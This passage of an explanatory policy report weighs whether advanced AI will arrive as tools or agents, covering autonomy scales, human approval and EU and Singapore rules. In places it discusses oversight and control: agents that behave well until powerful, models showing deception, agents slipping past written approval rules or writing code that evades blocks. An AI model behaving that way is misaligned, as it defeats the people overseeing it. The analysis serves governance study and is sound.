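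The two sides could agree that training on hard tasks produces systems that push through obstacles during a task. They dispute whether this turns into goals that outlast the task. Drexler says he only has to show that some safe arrangement exists, while his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous. That works as an argument about what is possible, but a forecast depends on what companies will choose to build, and Drexler's arrangement would often run faster without people involved.

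### When better tools make later agents more dangerous

If tools do eventually turn into agents, a long tool phase could make things worse, which is known as the "planning overhang" argument. If planning and forecasting tools improve for ten years before anyone builds a capable agent, the first one could use all of those tools at once. It would start out far more powerful than many people once expected. They thought the first agents would be bad at planning, so society could learn from their failures while they were still weak.

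Tools can also benefit agents more than people. A tool that raises machine planning to human level does little for people, who could already plan that well, but it gives an agent an ability it would otherwise lack. Subsidising tools could therefore be a reversing measure, one that helps if they stay tools and does harm if they mainly provide abilities for later agents. Some safety research has the same problem, because work that makes a tool's plans more reliable will also help an agent that uses the tool, and may not make the agent any easier to control.

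*The Agency Overhang*, a 2023 forum post, argues that it was already too late for the obvious response, which is to build agents early, while models are still weak. GPT-4, then a leading model, was superhuman in some respects but lacked planning ability. Programmers might quickly add that ability with scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Within a day of the release of AutoGPT, an early example of scaffolding, someone had told it to cause as much destruction and suffering as possible. The post recommends that developers stop training stronger models and carefully study agents built from weaker ones.

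Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was less worried about agents of this kind in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, also from 2023. He thought an agent that works through steps people can read was safer than a larger model that reaches the same ability by itself. He also expected early work on agents to use up easy improvements that would otherwise arrive in a rush later.

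He guessed that speeding up AI by one day in this way would give back half a day later, when AI was more powerful and a day of preparation was worth perhaps twice as much. On those numbers, the trade breaks even. But he was sympathetic to estimates ranging from zero to 0.9 days, which could make the trade clearly bad or clearly good. He strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents to improve safety.

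Agents are now common, so this overhang is probably smaller than it was in 2023. The argument applies mainly to policies that would hold agents back while letting tools improve. A ban on agents alone would build up an overhang, and whoever broke the ban first would benefit. Aguirre's plan partly avoids this because he would also cap computing power. The argument also leaves out what people could do with better tools in the meantime, such as fixing insecure software before a hostile agent attacks it. The overhang is a good reason to be careful about promoting ever more powerful tools, but it gives little reason to rush to build agents.

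### What could keep people deciding

Amdahl's law only accounts for time, but owners also care about losses. Suppose each human approval costs $20 in wages and delay, and one approval in a thousand prevents a serious mistake. The approvals are worth paying for if the average mistake would cost more than $20,000. That is unlikely for sorting email but quite likely for surgery or running a power station. As the AI gets more reliable, the approvals become harder to justify. If only one in a million prevents a serious mistake, the average mistake would have to cost more than $20 million.

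Even very large losses don't always lead firms to return decisions to people. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $400 million in less than an hour after faulty software sent out many unintended orders. According to Gwern, no firm in that business could be profitable with many people in the loop, so it was hard for anyone to find the fault in time. High-speed trading remained automated afterwards.

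Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of extreme losses may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some fields. One fear is that a single fault could affect many systems at once, as when someone hacks a whole fleet of drones. A law can require a doctor to sign every prescription, however much time that takes. An insurer might refuse to cover an agent whose failures it can't estimate, or charge less if a person approves large payments. These pressures could last for decades, or they could fade as agents build a good safety record or if countries that drop such requirements start to pull ahead.

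People may also keep making the decisions in areas where results are hard to check, such as foreign policy, where success can take years to show and people disagree about what it would look like. This makes an agent harder to train and gives its owner less evidence that it can be trusted. Human control should therefore last longer there than it did in chess. But the person in charge will also have trouble judging the AI's advice, and may increasingly rely on its judgement while still making the final decision.

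Many of the risks fall on people other than the owner. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people increase as users hand over more control, and they oppose building fully autonomous agents. A company has little financial reason to consider harm to outsiders unless the law makes it pay. Markets will therefore probably keep people involved in some decisions, but in fewer than would be best for society.

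Together these replies give good reason to expect that people will stay involved in at least some important decisions. They are weaker evidence that the most powerful systems will only ever be tools. The same system can act alone when a mistake would do little harm and ask for approval when it would do a lot, and most owners will want a system that can do both.

### How the 2012 predictions fared

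Karnofsky argued in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* that a tool should be the "default picture" of how general AI would work. He also suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligence calculates and executes in separate steps, as his definition requires.

By 2016 he was less sure. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that progress in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, had made it seem that an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He added that modern methods made it very hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

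Chatbots then made his original prediction look better. West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to judge the old debate. JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become more general than the tool camp expected but remained "extremely non-agentic". Daniel Kokotajlo replied that development was heading towards agents by default. He said he would count himself very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to learn as they went or to take long series of actions without people, and no coordinated slowdown explained it. Agents that work for hours by themselves are now ordinary products, so his prediction has passed that test more than a year before the five years are up.

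Karnofsky was right that useful general AI could come first as a tool, but that phase was short. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and, according to Scientific American, planned to release an agent code-named Operator in early 2025, a little over two years later. Gwern and Yudkowsky were right that software would do more than give advice. Gwern's claims about intelligence have a more mixed record, because models advanced a great deal by learning to predict a fixed collection of text, and reinforcement learning became central only later.

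None of this settles what the first *transformative* systems will be like, but it changes what each side has to explain. In 2012 Karnofsky could treat tools as the default because nearly all software could run that way. Anyone who now expects transformative AI to come first as a tool has to explain what will keep agents from coming first, whether that is a law, a treaty or a persistent technical problem.

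### What governments would do first

A government that accepted this view would treat any remaining tool phase as time to prepare for agents. It would fund research on how to monitor and stop them, beginning with weak ones. It would also require developers to test their models inside good scaffolding, because a model that seems harmless by itself may be dangerous once someone runs it in a loop. A company that wanted to give a model approved as a tool a bank account or permission to run code would need new approval.

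To delay agents, the government would have to limit the most capable models as well as their permissions, and persuade other countries to do the same. Kokotajlo thought avoiding agents would take this kind of coordination. In 2012, Karnofsky suggested that if people raced to launch agents to gain power, security measures should be used to stop them. Some of those measures, such as protecting models from theft, would be useful even if AI systems remained tools, since a stolen tool is dangerous too.

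Rules that require a person to approve every step would be a lower priority. Companies would press to weaken them as the delays hurt their business more, and tired reviewers would approve almost anything. The government would do better to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo and would do serious harm if they were wrong, and to make sure reviewers have enough time and information to refuse.

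## The case for treating AI as an ordinary technology under human control

Aguirre wants the law to keep powerful AI a tool, and Gwern gives reasons to doubt that such a law would last. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is already a tool and that people can stay in control of it without special bans.

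"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, and Narayanan has since put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution, so "normal" here covers transformative AI. The paper's use of "tool", like Aguirre's, is broader than Karnofsky's. It would include a system that books travel by itself, as long as people decide what the system may do and can correct it.

### Why use lags behind invention

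Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy as firms and institutions reorganise around it. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden leap in methods doesn't cause an equally sudden change in how people work.

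Electricity is their main example. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the benefits of electricity still barely showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from switching to electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Progress is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took over two decades because safety concerns limited how far each round could expand. Much of the knowledge in a firm is also unwritten, so an agent may have to learn each workplace separately.

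Narayanan presented measurements of AI agents' reliability in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Suppose an agent scores 70% on a test of 100 tasks. If it always succeeds at the same 70, a company can give it those and keep the rest. If its failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check all 100. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases. The team's measure of reliability includes this consistency, along with coping with small changes, recognising one's own failures and failing in ways that people can undo. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. In a paper with other researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend measuring reliability separately from accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

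Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: generality, automation, and use where the stakes are high. Aguirre would ban a similar combination, while Narayanan thinks companies that try to combine all three will mostly be disappointed. But these companies could harm other people first, and reliability could start improving faster.

The argument about slow adoption also has limits that its authors acknowledge. They exclude military AI from it, and they accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect gradual economic change than to feel safe from misuse.

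### Control that doesn't depend on alignment

Many people who worry about AI expect it to become more capable, then more powerful, and then impossible to control. They often put their hopes in alignment, which means getting a system to act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier by preventing capable systems from gaining much power.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against having people approve every step. Like Gwern, it predicts that reviewers would start approving steps without checking them, or that careful firms would lose to less careful ones. But engineers already use many methods between approving everything and trusting the system completely. A company can give an agent access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, and have software stop it when it crosses a set limit. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling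 a nuclear reactor, narrow automatic systems can do the fast part while people control the overall system.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. This seems to conflict with Bengio's claim that a guard must be at least as capable as the AI it monitors, but the two claims may be about different jobs. A simple program can enforce a $500 spending limit without understanding any of the purchases, but it can't detect whether a thousand permitted purchases add up to a dangerous plan. Ordinary controls therefore work best on agents with narrow permissions, and owners often have commercial reasons to widen those permissions.

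Narayanan and Kapoor expect normal business caution to catch many dangerous systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer to worries about clumsy systems, but a weaker one if a system behaves well until it has enough power to stop doing so. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, and treat it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, and better AI should help detect deception as well as make it possible. They may be right, but electrical machines never behaved differently because they were being inspected, so the history of electricity is no guide to whether deception or detection will improve faster.

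### Who is responsible when an AI system acts

In *AI is not an agent*, an article for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) rejects the view, voiced by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". In Margaryan's sense, an agent must have forethought, intention and the ability to reflect on its own actions, which machines currently lack. Treating a machine as an agent takes agency away from people in general and, in practice, gives it to those who design and control the machine. Margaryan also rejects the popular idea of AI as a "collaborator", because in a real collaboration both parties can bear moral responsibility.

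Sinha (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that talk of autonomous, superintelligent entities misdirects public concern and derails law and policy.

This is a strong argument about blame. If a bank's agent wrongly closes someone's account, the bank shouldn't be able to avoid blame, because it chose to use the agent. The argument is weaker as a guide to safety, because a system can carry out a long series of harmful actions without having intentions in Margaryan's sense. Even if the law holds the bank responsible, it may still need rules for stopping the agent.

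A March 2025 commentary in The Japan Times presents the issue as a choice for the industry between "AI as adviser" and "autonomous AI", which roughly correspond to tools and agents.

The economic case for advisers depends on how much people still add. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody understands well enough to take responsibility for. AI is shortening the second part, which was only about a third of the work. By Amdahl's law, even if that part took no time, the whole job would be only 1.5 times as fast. Cheaper work can also increase demand. A decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would nearly disappear within five years. They have since adopted AI enthusiastically, and their numbers have grown.

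The limit of 1.5 holds only as long as AI can't do the other two-thirds of the job. An AI adviser can also end up making the decisions in practice. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* asks whether "normal" is the right word for a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI, as Narayanan apparently described in an interview. Narayanan does want a limit on autonomy. In his July talk, he said that a world where AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned, and that preventing it would take policy and politics.

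### Resilience before restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy goal is resilience, or society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a convincing email to steal a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, but email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor would guard against biological weapons by screening orders for dangerous materials.

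They also prioritize reporting requirements for AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, early-warning systems, and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems. These measures help whether the main danger is a criminal with a tool or an agent that escapes control. Some opponents of the theory accept much of the policy. The essay *AI is not normal technology* says the theory's policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI isn't normal, which makes it more important not to slow down defensive uses.

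Narayanan and Kapoor would rely heavily on industry-specific regulators to deal with accidents. They point out that self-driving companies with better safety records have generally done better commercially, partly because regulators could revoke a company's licence, as they did with Cruise. The outcome was worse for social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation systems cause and companies had little reason to hold back. Sector regulation therefore needs good evidence about harm, which is another reason to require incident reports.

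Narayanan and Kapoor also want competition among AI companies, wide access to powerful models and several regulators instead of one. They acknowledge that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, which makes the policies reversing measures. They recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

Licensing models and limiting their release are low priorities on this view. Narayanan and Kapoor group such policies under "nonproliferation", the attempt to limit how many actors have powerful AI. They think the necessary knowledge is already too widespread and training costs are falling too fast for this to work. Relying on a few models would also mean that one flaw could affect everything built on them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. But their argument is about advanced AI, and a review in the legal journal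 Jotwell points out that it doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which asked whether AI is normal. By their account, Thompson accepts that AI is changing the labour market slowly but thinks its unpredictable dangers could justify keeping some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor would require a stronger justification the more a policy acts on predicted harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that publicly available models are at most a few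 months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to preserve that gap would have to keep adding restrictions.

They accept some milder measures. They consider export controls on chips modest, though not very effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading, and they think testing models before release could give defenders more time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this kind of time an "adaptation buffer" and says that opponents of nonproliferation must do more than show that it would fail, because the danger of misuse would remain.

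The theory of slow adoption creates a problem for this policy, because defenders have to adopt new technology too. A hospital may need years to replace insecure software, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it appears. A lead of a few months is therefore valuable, even if it can't last. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk, and that the US government is bad at the coordination resilience requires. In their reply to Thompson, they could find no concrete federal action even on widely supported measures such as transparency and auditing. In June 2026, a US executive order created a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators. According to the Hoover Institution, the order explicitly ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. The order fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice about what to avoid, but it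 doesn't provide the defences that were supposed to make restrictions unnecessary.

### Agents at work and AI that builds AI

Programmers have adopted coding agents quickly, which might seem to contradict the theory. Narayanan replies that AI is best at tasks whose results are easy to check, and that engineers using it are like crane operators, who let the machine do the lifting but still control it. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, goes further and says that people are adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". The theory allows for fast adoption where mistakes do little harm. But it would predict much less if its supporters decided, each time a field adopted agents quickly, that the work there had never been very consequential.

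AI research is a harder case. In May 2026, Anthropic said its Claude models had written 80% of the code it merged into its own software. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a later report on the company by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made two years' worth of progress at the previous rate in the past year, and that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the models would have made only 1.2 years' worth of progress without that help. METR considered the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the evidence METR considered most useful.

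The pseudonymous invertedpassion (2026) argues in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that a crude form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, is already happening. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years such a loop will produce systems that can overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

They answer that many of those limits lie outside the AI. Testing a new medicine can require thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, and a company can't avoid that by improving its model. They said in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan was more cautious by July 2026, when he called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. He still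 thought that nothing a company achieved in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October, he defended the general view on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, agrees that self-improvement is real but won't cause a sudden takeoff. Lambert also sees two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly, which would weaken a policy that relies on competition even if progress stayed gradual.

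The reply about outside limits works well for medicine but much less well for AI companies. An AI company invents the method, builds the product and is the first to use it, so it can skip most of the slow steps between invention and use. An agent that helps design the next model may have a great deal of influence before any hospital or airline regulator knows about it. Rules that apply only when outsiders use AI would not cover this work. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses, which could cover it.

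### What would count against this view

Narayanan and Kapoor have made some predictions that could turn out to be wrong, and other tests follow from their argument. These observations would weaken it:

- Organisations rapidly hand consequential decisions to agents, especially in fields with little regulation.
- AI clearly beats trained teams of people, using only simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.
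- General-purpose agents become reliable enough to work alone where mistakes are very costly.
- Self-improvement inside AI companies quickly leads to large changes outside them, despite the need for trials, new equipment and reorganisation.

The second prediction is hard to test fairly. In 2025 they added that people's abilities grow as their tools improve, including AI tools, so a fair test has to fix in advance what help the human team may use. They also planned to turn their leaderboard of AI agents into an early-warning system that would show when agents reach the level needed to transform a particular field. Reaching that level would test whether the other barriers are as strong as they think, but it wouldn't refute their argument.

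They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything. This makes early warning especially important to their plan to change course if necessary. A government can fund better software security within a year, but a licensing agency or a treaty takes much longer to set up and might not be ready in time if work began only after the warning.

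## Whether the law can tell a tool from an agent

Aguirre's limit on autonomy would need a legal test for when a system has become an agent. A rule requiring companies to seek new approval before giving a tool a bank account would need the same test, as would an exemption for passive systems from strict liability (the duty to pay for harm whether or not one was careless). The test is hard to write because whether a system is an agent depends heavily on the software around the model and on how people use it, and either can change within hours.

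### One model, two products

Suppose a dentist's office uses a language model to answer patients who want to move an appointment. In one version, the model drafts a reply, and a receptionist reads it and presses "send". In the other, the software sends the draft as soon as it is ready. The two programs could differ by a single word:

```
draft = model("Reply to this patient: " + message)
show(draft)          # second version: send(draft)
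```

This is the change from "report" to "execute" that worried Tallinn, except that somebody now makes it in ordinary software outside the AI. They can do this without the involvement or knowledge of the company that trained the model.

A few more lines of code produce a system that can work through a whole task. Mitchell and colleagues describe five levels of AI system and give sample code for each. At the lowest level, the program prints what the model writes. At the second, the model chooses which of two paths the program follows, and at the third it picks a tool and the settings to use. At the fourth, the program runs in a loop, `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()`, and the model decides what to do next and when to stop. At the fifth, the model writes new code and the program runs it.

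Scaffolding of this kind used to produce poor agents. When researchers introduced GAIA, a test for assistants that use tools, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, reports that several top agent systems have since scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The regulators warn that some of this gain may come from tuning agents to the test. Even so, a government can no longer assume that a model sold for conversation would make a bad agent.

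The dentist's program also shows that many cases fall between tool and agent. The version that sends its own replies acts without approval but doesn't plan, and many definitions of an agent require planning over several steps. A receptionist who approves a hundred unread drafts with one click decides no more than the minister who signs whatever the model recommends.

### Scales instead of a single line

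Many researchers have given up on a yes-or-no answer and proposed scales. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role the user plays:

- **Operator:** the user plans and directs the work, and the AI helps when asked.
- **Collaborator:** both of them plan and do tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Consultant:** the AI leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
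- **Approver:** the AI asks only when it is stuck or needs someone to sign off on a consequential action.
- **Observer:** the AI makes every decision, and the user can only read the logs or press an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels of autonomy with one agent, keeping its model, tools and computer the same. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the first level, the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At the fifth, it finds the data, writes the code to analyse it and delivers a finished report. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from how capable the system is. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things a system can do. A program that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision has high autonomy,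 but it can't do much except calculate.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the power to affect the surroundings, and goal complexity covers how well a system can break a goal into parts and balance them. They scored four real systems:

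| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude get the same score for autonomy, although AlphaGo can only place stones on a simulated board and Claude can operate a computer. A law based on autonomy alone would treat them alike.

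The efficacy score also helps in assessing tools. It combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the system affects the world only through people. A system with comprehensive influence in a mediated environment scores 4, the same as the Waymo car. So an AI that only gave advice could count as very powerful if enough people acted on its advice, which a scale of autonomy would not capture. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the efficacy levels are only rough guides, and that regulators may need to weight them differently for particular uses.

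The British regulators have a simpler spectrum with five levels. A "tool" does only what the user asks at that moment, such as summarising a document. An "assistant" can plan a few steps and use approved software, but leaves the user to carry out its proposals. An "operator" handles a limited job from start to finish once someone authorises it, such as submitting an expense claim. A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work itself but needs approval for high-impact decisions. An "autonomous actor" manages resources and improves itself with little human help. In March 2026, the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level and considered the top two levels still largely theoretical.

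These vocabularies use the same words for different things. Feng and colleagues use "operator" for the user of the least autonomous system, while the regulators use it for a system in the middle of their spectrum. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes another scale on which the AI is a "consultant" at level two, whereas Feng and colleagues call the user a consultant at level three. A statute that borrowed one of these words without its definition could easily cover the wrong systems.

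### Duties that rise with autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think oversight should be stricter the more independently a system acts. A system that can do one automated task might need only a periodic review, while one that usually works alone might need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the five user roles and also calls for stricter controls at higher levels. The six-level scale for driving automation is a precedent. It specifies when a human driver has to stay engaged and when the car can drive itself.

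The best argument for graded duties is that one product is often a tool for some jobs and an agent for others. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the software company Dayos handles internal IT requests. For about 60% of them, such as password resets, an agent does the work without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. The remaining 10% are high-severity jobs such as security changes. A law that classified the whole system as either a tool or an agent would misclassify a large share of these requests.

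Graded duties also reduce the reward for staying just below a threshold, since a small increase in autonomy brings only a small increase in duties. But someone has to determine the level, and Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test agents and issue "autonomy certificates". Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it fell short of the required score, they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it passed. The amount of help it needed would determine its level. The certificate would cover the agent only with the tools and in the setting tested, so a new tool or setting would require renewal.

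This is probably the most practical proposal for measuring autonomy, but a developer might get a lower rating by making the agent ask for unnecessary approvals, then removing them after the test. Products that gain new tools every few weeks would also need frequent renewals, although the proposal includes a faster process for minor changes. And the levels don't always track risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn its own revenue once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click.

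### The case for a line that inspectors can check

Supporters of crisp lines can reply that enforceability matters more than subtlety. A company needs to know whether the law covers a system before building it, and a court needs a question it can answer. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a system at level two can do "a range of" automated tasks, while one at level three can do "the majority". A regulator and a company's lawyers could argue for months about which level applies. If the company classifies its own product, it also has a strong incentive to pick the lower level.

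Mitchell and colleagues also use a scale of autonomy, but they draw a firm line at the top by opposing *fully* autonomous agents. They define these as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. At the four lower levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code might get around the block in a way no developer foresaw.

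To reach this position, they collected claims about agents from research, product marketing and news reports, and sorted the claims by the values at stake, such as privacy and safety. They found no clear benefit from the last step to full autonomy that would offset the added risks. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another.

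The missile case is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is less relevant to agents that do ordinary office work. The rest of the evidence consists of carefully sorted arguments, with no measurements of harm. Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of full autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they suggest exceptions for work so complex that human intervention would introduce errors and for closed environments where the agent can't affect anything outside.

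The proposed line is also less clear than it looks. Coding agents write and run their own code every day, usually within limits that someone has set. A ban on all such code would cover some of the most widely used agents. If the law banned only code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", inspectors would have to decide which constraints count, which would reopen the argument about degrees.

Legal limits on particular *actions* seem more promising. An inspector can use payment records to check compliance with a rule such as "No payment above $500 without a person's approval", without deciding what kind of system made the payment. A law could combine a few such rules with duties that increase gradually.

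### Where a rule can attach

A rule can apply to the model, to the product built on it, to the permissions people give it or to the use they make of it. Each choice leaves a different way out:

| The rule applies to | Example | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Extra testing for models trained to use tools | Add scaffolding to a model that the rule doesn't cover |
| Product | Registration of anything sold as an agent | Call it an assistant, or sell it in parts |
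| Permissions | No payments without a person's approval | Approve everything automatically |
| Use | Safety checks for AI that screens job applicants | Claim that the AI only prepares the decision |

Rules for AI models cover the fewest companies, which makes them easier to enforce, but they don't distinguish tools from agents. They apply equally to an email program that waits for a receptionist's approval and one that acts without it.

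Rules for products depend heavily on labels. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's classification depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider describes in its instructions and marketing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if it promotes those uses elsewhere. Anyone who gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. Selling the parts of a system separately may not avoid the classification either. *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that if several agents feed information to a system that makes decisions, the Commission would classify the whole arrangement as one system.

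Permissions come closest to capturing the difference between a tool and an agent. IMDA distinguishes agents that can only read data from those that can also change it, and asks whether the changes are reversible. But permissions can be much broader than they sound. For example, permission to use a computer and a browser lets an agent do almost anything a person could do with them.

How a company enforces the limit also matters. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can act through chat apps, IMDA recommends building human approval into the system where possible. If the only safeguard is a written instruction to ask first, the model may "forget" it or someone may find a way around it. A law that required approval would therefore have to specify that the software be built so that it can't act without it.

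None of this stops people who run an open-weight model on their own computer and write their own scaffolding. A bank or an email provider could still limit what the resulting agent does with an account. A government would also need rules for models or uses to deal with misuse of a tool's answers.

### What the European Union and Singapore chose

The EU's AI Act does not define an agent. It covers any "AI system", which it defines in part as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes the boundary between agents and other AI as "blurry and still evolving" and says the existing definitions are broad enough to include agents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in April 2026 that the Act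 covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*).

The difference between a tool and an agent has little effect on whether the EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that, in the Commission's view, human involvement can't change the classification because it doesn't change what a system is for. The law requires human oversight once a system counts as high-risk. A company that sells software for choosing between job applicants can't escape the rules just by having a manager make the final choice.

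The Act has exemptions that resemble a category for harmless tools. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists four: systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. The Commission wants to interpret these exemptions narrowly. A system loses its exemption if it is part of a larger system, including an agentic one, whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

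This approach should hold up fairly well whether transformative AI comes first as a tool or as an agent, because hiring software, for example, can do harm as either. It is weaker on loss of control, which isn't one of the listed uses. For that, the EU relies more on its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses "systemic risk", and providers of such models have to assess and manage the risks of agentic use. The high-risk rules don't start until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and the guidelines on classification are non-binding.

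Singapore launched a framework specifically for agents in January 2026 and updated it in May. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 papers and found no other formal framework devoted to agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. Its working description is that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, to achieve a goal that a user sets. IMDA concentrates on agents built on generative AI, whereas the British regulators' definition also covers other algorithms, such as recommender systems.

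IMDA then separately assesses what each agent can do, which it calls the agent's "action-space", and how freely the agent can decide what to do. A programming agent that can read any file to diagnose a fault but can't change anything has a small action-space and a good deal of autonomy. One that can also browse the web and edit files, but only with approval at each step, has a large action-space and little autonomy. Separating the two is more useful than asking whether either system is "really" an agent, because the first needs limits on what it can read and the second needs an attentive reviewer.

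Singapore can use a loose definition because the framework is voluntary, so nobody pays a fine for misjudging an agent's autonomy. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes, however, that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A country that wanted to make the same ideas binding would have to turn "action-space" into a list of specific permissions and update it as companies find new things for agents to do.

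## What systems in use in 2025 and 2026 show

A government that wants to regulate agents through their permissions needs to know which permissions people already give them. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can see how customers use their products but also profit from selling them.

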